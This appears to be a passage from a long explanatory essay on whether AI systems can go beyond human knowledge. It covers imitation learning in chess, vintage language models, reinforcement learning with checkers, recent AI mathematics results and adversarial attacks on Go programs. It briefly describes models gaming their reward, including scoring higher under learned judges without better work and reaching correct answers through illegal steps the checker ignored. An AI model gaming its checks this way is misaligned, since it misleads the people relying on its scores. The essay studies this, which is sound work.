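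| Temperature | The six make varied mistakes | The six make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature helps only where the right answer is already more common than any particular wrong one. When players make different mistakes, the best move can be the most common choice even if it is chosen only 40% of the time, so a low-temperature model plays it and beats every player it learned from. But if the players share a mistake that is more common than the best move, a low temperature makes the model useless.

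Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outdo even a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random, because the random mistakes are scattered over many wrong answers.

### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They did not give the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

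The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent scores roughly 95% against them, so the first model played far better than the people it imitated. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared.

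Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move in 100 games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably for much of the game and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of the blunders.

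The third model did not exceed its limit of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players it learned from were too alike. In positions that came up more than 100 times, they found that moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500. On this account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but random errors don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players share gaps in their understanding, which a vote among them can't fill.

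That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A model this small, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 no matter whose games it learns from. The measurement of variety also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. Lichess gives new players a rating of 1500, so none of these models was strong. The researchers acknowledge that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised.

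### Relying on the right person

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outdo its sources. It can cancel out their errors, rely on the right expert for each subject, or combine facts when no single person knew them all. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. They built this world from a network of Wikidata facts, replacing the real names with fictional ones so that a pretrained model could not already know the answers.

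For the first route, they created 100 experts who each believed the truth about 20% of the facts and something false about the rest. They then trained GPT-2 on ten million paragraphs by these experts. At a temperature of 0, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly, while at a temperature of 1 it stayed close to the experts' 20%. The reason is the same as in the chess example. About 20 experts agree on the true answer to a question, while the other 80 give many different wrong names.

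As Abreu and colleagues point out, real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it, and a vote would preserve those. The second route can still work if people write more about what they know.

Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions on cryptography, and the reverse is true of a cryptographer. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer 80% of the text about cryptography, a model that copied them would be right 78% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%), beating both without a low temperature. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every expert is equally likely to have answered every question. If the two had written equally about both subjects, the model would score 60%, the same as each of them.

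In the experiment on this route, each expert was right about only 1% or 10% of the invented world, mostly within a particular area. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas. But even at the loosest setting, an expert that knew nothing about an area left out 80% of the facts it might have got wrong there. Many people on the internet show less restraint, so we probably can't infer much from the near-perfect scores about how well this route works with web text.

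### Joining facts that no one had joined

The third route can produce an answer that isn't in anyone's writing. One person may know that Anna works for a certain company, and another may know which town the company is based in. A model trained on both people's writing could identify the town where Anna's employer is based, although neither person could.

Abreu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts. To show it what a two-step question looks like, they included as many as 80,000 two-step facts in which one expert knew both steps. Then they asked it questions whose two steps were known by different experts. With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names occur most often. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%.

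The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so it evidently had both facts needed for most answers but failed to combine them. When it could write out the intermediate step, such as the name of Anna's employer, its accuracy rose to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this changes the task to an easier kind, since the model then answers two questions that some expert could have answered.

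The experiment used a small model, but much larger ones can apparently do this with real documents. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*, the historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who drew Yale University's anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey through Canada. The model proposed a French aristocrat who had served there as a British officer that year, and suggested checking his diary, which a university library in Cleveland holds on microfilm. The handwriting matched, and the diary mentions sketches made on the same journey.

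The account comes from the person who ran the test, and the model searched the web as well as using what it had learned in training. Even so, the clues had been in separate collections, and nobody had connected them in more than 200 years. The identification could also be checked. It relied only on facts that people had already recorded, as do all three routes. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

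### Predicting what Tycho Brahe saw

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that training on human text can take a model beyond what all the text's authors knew. On the book's website, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets night after night in the late 16th century but never found the laws of their motion.

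Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has read only texts from up to 1601 and has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Brahe only had to look at the sky and write down where Mars was, but the AI has to work out the position before it sees the entry. Its loss falls if it can predict when Mars will seem to reverse direction among the stars, as it does about every two years. Training strengthens whatever parts of the AI help with this, whether or not any human has had the same idea. An AI that became good enough at predicting Brahe's notes would have learned something about the planets that Brahe did not know.

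The If Anyone Builds It piece *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* makes the same point with a medical report that breaks off just before the result of a blood test. The doctor who wrote the report had seen the result and only had to write it down. A model predicting the result has to infer the patient's blood chemistry from the symptoms, which is harder.

This is a good answer to the claim that an imitator can't aim higher than the people it imitates. Much human writing records things that the writer observed but could not have predicted, so a perfect predictor would have to understand more than the writer did. But training may reward this understanding only weakly, because journals like Brahe's make up a tiny share of all text and barely affect the average loss. The reward is much stronger when the same understanding helps predict many texts, as knowledge of basic medicine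 does.

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly concede that today's language models look "not quite there yet", and mention that models trained on orbits fail to apply Newton's mechanics. They also say it is unknown whether language models in particular can learn enough to automate science.

The orbit experiment weakens their example less than they concede. A model that only fits ellipses has still outdone Brahe, since Kepler found the ellipses in Brahe's records. The more serious difference is that the orbit model learned from millions of simulated solar systems without measurement errors, while Brahe had only the real one to observe.

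A model also doesn't always write the best account it has learned. A system that predicts an author's observations learns to predict the author's errors too. Brahe believed that the earth stands still and the sun goes round it. If we asked an ideal predictor to continue his treatise, it would produce a defence of that view, even if it had learned a better one in order to predict the journal. Getting the better account out of the model would take a suitable prompt or further training.

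Their more modest argument avoids most of these difficulties. An AI could learn ordinary patterns of human reasoning and then apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. That would be the chess result on a larger scale, and it wouldn't require any ideas that are new to people.

### Models that have read only old texts

Researchers can turn the Brahe example into a real experiment by training a model only on text from before a certain date and testing it on later discoveries. They call these vintage models. Talkie, the largest that its developers know of, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether it could learn to program, although its training text predates digital computers.

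They gave the model a few short Python programs as examples in the prompt and 100 attempts at each new problem. The model did far worse than one of the same design trained on web pages, though larger vintage models did better than smaller ones. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

In one notable success, the prompt gave Talkie a Python program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for the program that decodes it. Talkie copied the first program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understands inverse functions. Talkie almost certainly did not find the answer in its training text, because Python appeared about 60 years later. But the change is a single character, and a model that tends to repeat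 its examples with small variations might make it by chance in 100 attempts.

Some information from after 1930 has leaked into Talkie. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name the American president of 1936 and several of his laws, and the present one can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This information enters the training data through misdated books and through modern introductions and footnotes in old ones. Modern models also influenced the chat version, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers during training and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied one side of its practice conversations.

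The leaks are patchy, however. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) asked the chat version for a picture of a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a modern format that describes drawings in code. It replied that such a picture "was generated in 1860", with the bird perched on the saddle.

Other projects show how hard it is to prove that a model is free of later material. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese texts from before 1840. At first, Liu used a program that dated many of the books by the first dynasty mentioned in their opening lines. It misread the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, as the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave the trained model a list of emperors' reigns up to 1840, it began to name the next reign, which started after that date.

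After a thorough cleaning, Liu still found at least four books from after 1840 and, in a single medical classic, 2,741 notes by an editor of 1924. None of the tests on the finished model had revealed this material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks *TypewriterLM*, a model with a 1913 cut-off, for leaks by asking it about 2,344 dated events, including many from after the cut-off. The paper warns that this check works only if the model can recall events from before the cut-off, because a model that recalls little may pass even if later text leaked into its training data.

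### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis tests for scientific discovery directly. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from 22 billion tokens of text, mostly from the 19th century or earlier. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one version, which Hla trained with reinforcement learning on observations that the physics of the time could not explain. These included the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of light from hot objects, and radioactive decay. The model has to explain why the physics it learned fails in each case, and another language model judges its answers.

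According to Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the 22 billion tokens used to train the standard model include some text from after 1900, which is one reason to doubt the results. Hla therefore trained a separate series of models on a stricter collection of text.

Stricter filtering still leaves two kinds of hindsight. Someone who knows which puzzles turned out to matter selects them for the model, whereas a physicist in 1900 faced many unexplained results without such a guide. A judge with knowledge of modern physics can also steer the model towards modern answers by rewarding them. Levine and colleagues report a similar effect on talkie's style, with the earlier version writing in the numbered lists of modern websites after reinforcement learning. If GPT-1900 produces a sentence that sounds like Planck or Einstein, it is therefore hard to tell how much of it is the model's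 own reasoning.

Hla also trained a related model on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. According to *GPT-1905*, the model learned about Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not about special relativity or the photon. It is therefore a fairer stand-in than GPT-1900 for a physicist just before Einstein's first great papers, though it is no larger.

### Could a model have found general relativity?

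Hassabis's test is much harder, since a model must arrive at general relativity from what people knew in 1910, and none of these models is quite suited to it. Talkie's training data include 15 years of writing about the theory. GPT-1905's data stop before special relativity, which general relativity builds on. TypewriterLM comes closest with its 1913 cut-off, but it has only 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on only 54 billion tokens of English text, according to Liu. Einstein published in German, so an English model would get much of the relevant physics second-hand.

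Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model would fail to find Einstein's theory even under good conditions. Einstein had too few observations to find it as a statistical pattern, and he could not have deduced its starting assumptions, because deduction itself requires assumptions. Zahavy concludes that Einstein instead used abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. He concedes that a modern model could plausibly work out the theory's consequences if given Einstein's assumptions. To overcome this limit, he proposes models that learn from more than text and can simulate the physical world consistently.

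The shortage of observations is an obstacle, but it doesn't show that the step is impossible for a language model. When data are scarce, conclusions depend more on inductive bias, in people as well as in machines. Language models can also propose explanations from little evidence, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with the sketchbook, although "this man drew it" is a familiar kind of explanation and "gravity is the curvature of space and time" was not. Zahavy would need to show that language models can't produce unfamiliar kinds of explanation, and a position paper without experiments can't do that.

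The existing vintage models can't settle the question either. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. On its questions about the knowledge of the period, two versions of talkie scored 20% and 23%, while the modern models Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 scored 98% and 94%. Old training text doesn't fully explain talkie's low scores, because Qwen2.5 7B, a small model trained on modern text, scored only 26%, and a version with 72 billion parameters scored 50%. Talkie came first when the test instead compared the probabilities that models gave to ready-made answers, partly because it was familiar with the style. Still, a model that answers only about a fifth of such questions correctly in its own words is unlikely to overturn the physics of its time, though these results don't show what a larger one could do.

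Larger vintage models will run short of text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which they think is enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That may be only about a tenth of what the leading models of early 2024 used, by Felin and Holweg's estimate, and a 1910 cut-off would leave less. The text is also of poor quality. In tests with the same amount of computation, ordinary scans of old books were only 30% as useful for training as copies typed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

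The talkie team hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. Liu's October survey of vintage models lists none larger than the existing talkie. For now, a failure on Hassabis's test could easily come from too little text or too small a model, so it would not show that learning from human writing cannot go beyond what people already know.

Small models are more useful for measuring trends. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how well talkie predicted their wording. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then leveled off. Repeating this with models of several sizes would show whether larger ones anticipate the future better and how far ahead. Pairing each with a modern model of the same design, as the team did for talkie, helps separate the effects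 of old text and model size.

A success would be more informative than a failure, as long as it couldn't be explained by leaked training data or by a judge reading later physics into the model's answer. Asking for a number would help with the judging. Newton's physics implies that the sun bends a passing ray of starlight by at most about 0.87 arcseconds, a tiny fraction of a degree, while general relativity gives 1.75. Nobody had measured the bending by 1910. If a model derived the larger figure, nobody would need to judge whether its answer sounded like Einstein, but someone would still have to check that its training data contained no later physics books.

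## Learning from trials and checked answers

A system can learn things that no human text contains by trying something and finding out whether it worked. It proposes a move or an answer, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the system more likely to produce what scored well. In games or mathematics, this can uncover consequences of the rules that people have never worked out. Experiments can also uncover facts that nobody has recorded.

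### Go with and without human games

The board game Go suits this kind of learning because its rules determine who has won. A program can play against itself millions of times and get a reliable result after every game.

DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating people. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2016 that they had trained a network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games by strong human players. It chose the same move as the human 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the moves it had played more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. This rewards some bad moves in games the network won, but over many games good moves turn up more often in wins. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate people.

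The team used games the program played against itself to train a second network, which estimated who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible sequences of moves. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero, which the team presented in 2017, learned without any human games, starting from the rules and random moves. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its network, and this search usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to choose the search's moves and to predict the winner, which improved the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

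For comparison, the team trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse. So at least in Go, a learning machine can know more than people. The chess models that outplayed the players they learned from relied on a kind of majority vote among human moves, but AlphaGo Zero learned without any human moves.

### The same loop in mathematics

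Developers begin with a pretrained language model because random tokens almost never form a correct solution. If a problem has a known answer, a checker gives the model's final answer a score of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. For proofs, developers can use Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. An early OpenAI system, described in *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), learned to solve some high-school competition problems in Lean.

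In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program compares them:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, without anyone having to write an example solution.

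If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose score stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a path-finding task that the model never solved by chance. The model learned nothing with any of them, although two were designed to give credit for partial progress and trained for about five times as long. All the methods succeeded on a version that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

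A very low success rate is nearly as bad. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time. The loop can produce knowledge that isn't in the training text, but it has to start from something the model already does occasionally.

### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI should learn mainly from its own interaction with the world. They expect high-quality human data to run out and point out that, by definition, it doesn't include new theorems and technologies. A system trained on the human thought of 300 years ago might explain motion with Newton's mechanics, but to get further it would have to test ideas against the world, as people did.

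Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton also object to training on human judgements of a system's proposals. If a person scores a plan before anyone tries it, the system can't discover a plan that is better than the person realises. They would instead use the measured results of the system's actions. For example, an assistant that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps. These numbers are stand-ins for fitness, so a system might improve them without making the person any fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's feedback could change which measurements count.

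AlphaGo Zero supports the case for learning from experience well, but it could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner. It is less clear how far experience can take a language model, which must already succeed sometimes in order to learn this way.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

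pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it solves six of them 80% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 60% |

The training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but has reduced the number of problems the model can solve at all.

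Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared several open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. They concluded that the training made models find correct solutions more often but did not teach them new kinds of reasoning.

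With so many attempts, a model may get the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. For 25 of these problems from one school-level set, the original model had at least one valid solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass many tests.

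*ProRL*, a 2025 reply, argues that longer training can make some problems solvable that the original model misses even in a great many attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests how both claims could be true. It tracked individual problems during training and found that the trained model solved some that the original had not solved in 256 attempts, but failed a larger number that the original had solved, so the total fell. Some of these changes would happen by chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

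Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether training can teach a model to combine skills. They made up rules for transforming strings of text, so the rules could not have been in the pretraining data. The model first learned the rules one at a time. Reinforcement learning on single rules didn't teach it to combine them, but training on pairs did, and the model then managed longer combinations than any it had practised. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's separate parts. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues think Yue's result holds only for tasks the original model already does fairly well.

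Other experiments found narrower gains. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model practised chains of three to five small algebra problems, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if earlier training had included two-part chains. Otherwise the model didn't improve, even though it could do the separate parts. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on single mathematical skills, little success at combining them, and accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

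### A model that found its own shortcuts

These studies mostly used models whose pretraining data nobody could search completely, so an apparently new skill may have been in the data already. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language. Each of the language's 20 symbols could stand for certain strings. If b stands for "dff", c for "ae" and a for "bc", a solver can shrink "dffae" to "bae", then to "bc" and finally to "a".

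During pretraining, the model was trained only on single steps like these, in both directions. In reinforcement learning, it had to shrink a long string to a given symbol, and it scored 1 if it reached that symbol in the right format. Its output was limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that weren't in its pretraining data, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The researchers knew every rule of the language, so they could confirm that the shortcuts were valid.

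The checker tested only the format and the final symbol, so an attempt containing an illegal step could still score 1. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. The model trained by imitation copied the illegal steps along with the useful ones, and most of the shortcuts it used were invalid. GRPO also learns from failures, so training makes a kind of step less likely if it appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

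The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an open language model, on simplifying logical circuits. After training on examples of single steps, it solved 39 of 40 problems that were short enough to do step by step. Reinforcement learning then let it solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four harder levels within 16 attempts, while the earlier version rarely solved such problems in 1,024 attempts. The model also correctly used one shortcut that it had never needed in training.

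Pretraining still mattered, because the artificial language model never reliably found the shortcuts when it had rarely seen several shrinking steps in a row. Even so, the study is good evidence against the stronger view, in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or lose what the original model contains. That view can be defended only if "contains" includes solutions so improbable that nobody would ever see them.

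A model can start solving long problems that were practically out of reach by becoming more reliable at the kinds of steps it can already do. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate for each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. Practice does not always help this much, and on the shortest-route task reinforcement learning never beat the best ordinary training.

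### What carries over to other tasks

A model that gets better at the tasks it practises may get worse at others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 8 billion parameters in one simulated setting at a time, and tested it in all four. The settings were household tasks, online shopping, pushing a box through a maze and working in a science laboratory. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed.

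| Practice in | Household | Shopping | Box puzzle | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shopping | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Box puzzle | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Practice in one setting greatly improved performance there but hurt it in every other setting. The realism of the practice setting made little difference to this damage. Practising on the box puzzle, an abstract grid, did less damage than practising realistic household tasks. The researchers think settings do less damage when they require longer plans and present more information to sort through, though four settings are too few to establish this.

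They tested the second idea by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw. In the version of the experiment shown above, this raised the average success rate in the other settings by 6% to 33% of its previous value. Having the model write out its reasoning during training also helped preserve its other skills.

Before the experiment, the model had seen demonstrations from every setting except the box puzzle. Liu and colleagues found that the demonstrations made the skills they covered more resistant to later damage, while performance on the box puzzle suffered more. Commercial developers train much larger models on many kinds of task at once, so those models may lose less skill. But success on mathematics problems with checked answers doesn't by itself show that a model has improved at medicine or history.

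### New mathematics in 2026

Most mathematics tests for AI use problems whose answers are already known. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of such problems. The score is remarkable, but mathematicians learn nothing new from a correct answer to one of these problems. Open problems are a better test of whether a system can go beyond human knowledge.

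Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the conjectures from that list because he considered them significant and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

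GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total. It solved one of these in all six attempts and another in only one of three. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on these extra attempts, and most of the conjectures that remained unsolved had received two to five of them.

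A high pass@k is useful in practice here because the checker identifies the one good proof among the failures. A user who can run many attempts therefore benefits even from a model that succeeds only occasionally.

The five solutions are strictly new, since nobody had published an answer for the models to learn, but the models could consult 476,000 mathematics papers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, with many of the solutions coming from a single OpenAI release.

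OpenAI published that release on 6 October. It consists of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain several proofs or consequences of one result. The number of separate discoveries is therefore well below 722.

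| Verification of OpenAI's manuscripts | Status |
|---|---|
| Main results with a Lean version | About 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn on 7 October after a sign error | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised | 14 |
| Endorsement by the mathematicians OpenAI consulted | None |

The first three rows come from Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The mathematicians in the last row are an independent advisory group. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the group has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

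A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem and judge whether the result matters. Someone must also check that the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions already in the literature.

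A complicated example is OpenAI's best-known result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity growing without limit. On 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof and that it passed a Lean check.

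The system built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. Credit is in dispute because another pair of mathematicians say they were using the same method on the problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof and the written paper contain different arguments. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version is a correct solution. So the answer appears to be new and correct, but the main idea came from people.

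OpenAI also announced on 26 October that a model had proved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. The company has not released the 1,147-page proof, which is with a committee of five physicists. Until others can examine it, the claim deserves much less weight than a result with a public proof.

Other results seem more original. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

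Together, these results contradict Felin and Sako's claim that AI can't produce anything original far outside its training data. The claim could still hold if every new proof counted as close to old ones because it follows from known axioms, but by that standard human mathematicians don't produce anything original either. The results don't show how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, because the systems also trained on vast amounts of text and used a great deal of computation on each problem.

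### When checking is slow or unreliable

Even in mathematics, proofs can't always be checked quickly. The proof that settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a derivation of an advanced result missing from Lean's library. Without a formal version, an expert has to read the proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten research-level problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

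Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no agreed test. TechSpot gives creative work and ethical questions as examples. A scoring system trained on human judgements can stand in for a checker, but the model may then learn to get higher scores without producing better work. Even an exact checker rewards only what it measures, as shown by the model that reached the right symbol through illegal steps.

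In the natural sciences, checking an answer can require an experiment, which can take a long time. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games. A laboratory running 1,000 day-long experiments at a time would need more than 13 years to complete that many trials. Many experiments last longer, and some would harm people. A system that already knows a good deal can learn from far fewer trials, which is one reason to combine experience with human text.

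A simulation is faster, but it can teach a system only what follows from the rules people built into it. If those rules leave out a side effect of a drug, simulating more patients will not reveal it.

### Gaps in a program's own games

A Go program trained on millions of its own games can still have serious weaknesses, even though Go has a perfect checker and games take little time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022. They trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. KataGo stayed fixed during this training, so the opponent could keep trying until it found moves that KataGo handled badly.

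The opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It was not a good player in general, and an amateur could beat it. Its main method was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. The same method worked against other strong programs, and a skilled human amateur learned to win this way without a computer's help.

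KataGo learned from games it played against itself, and such rings were evidently too rare in those games for it to learn to judge whether they were safe. A program that generates its own data therefore still has a training distribution, which covers the positions its way of playing tends to produce. A position that is easy for a person to understand can fall outside that distribution, even when the program is superhuman.

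KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, which helped against the known attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the old attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three defences, mostly with other versions of the ring.

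## What no learner can know from any data

A Go program that misjudges rings of stones can improve when its developers add more examples of them to its training. But more data can't fill every gap in a learner's knowledge. The information needed to answer a question may not be available anywhere, and for some problems no method could give the right answer every time, even with all the information there is.

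### Facts that left no record

Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, and only seven survive complete. A model could learn his style from those seven and write a convincing eighth, but it couldn't know whether he ever wrote those lines. If two lost plays would have left exactly the same traces today, no learner, human or machine, can tell which one existed. Scholars still find fragments on ancient papyri, so it is often unclear whether a fact is lost for good.

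Private facts are different because somebody knows them. A bank card's four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. A model trained on millions of leaked PINs would learn which ones are popular and guess better than chance, but would still usually be wrong about a particular card. The model can therefore know less about a card than the cardholder does. But nobody knows the PINs of a million strangers either, so private facts don't prevent a model from knowing more overall than any one person.

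People also have tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't fully put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Text contains little of it, though a robot might acquire it through practice. Perhaps nobody has counted the fish in a certain lake, but a system with the right instruments could. These are limits on learning from what people have written down, not on learning in general.

### Predicting how a life turns out

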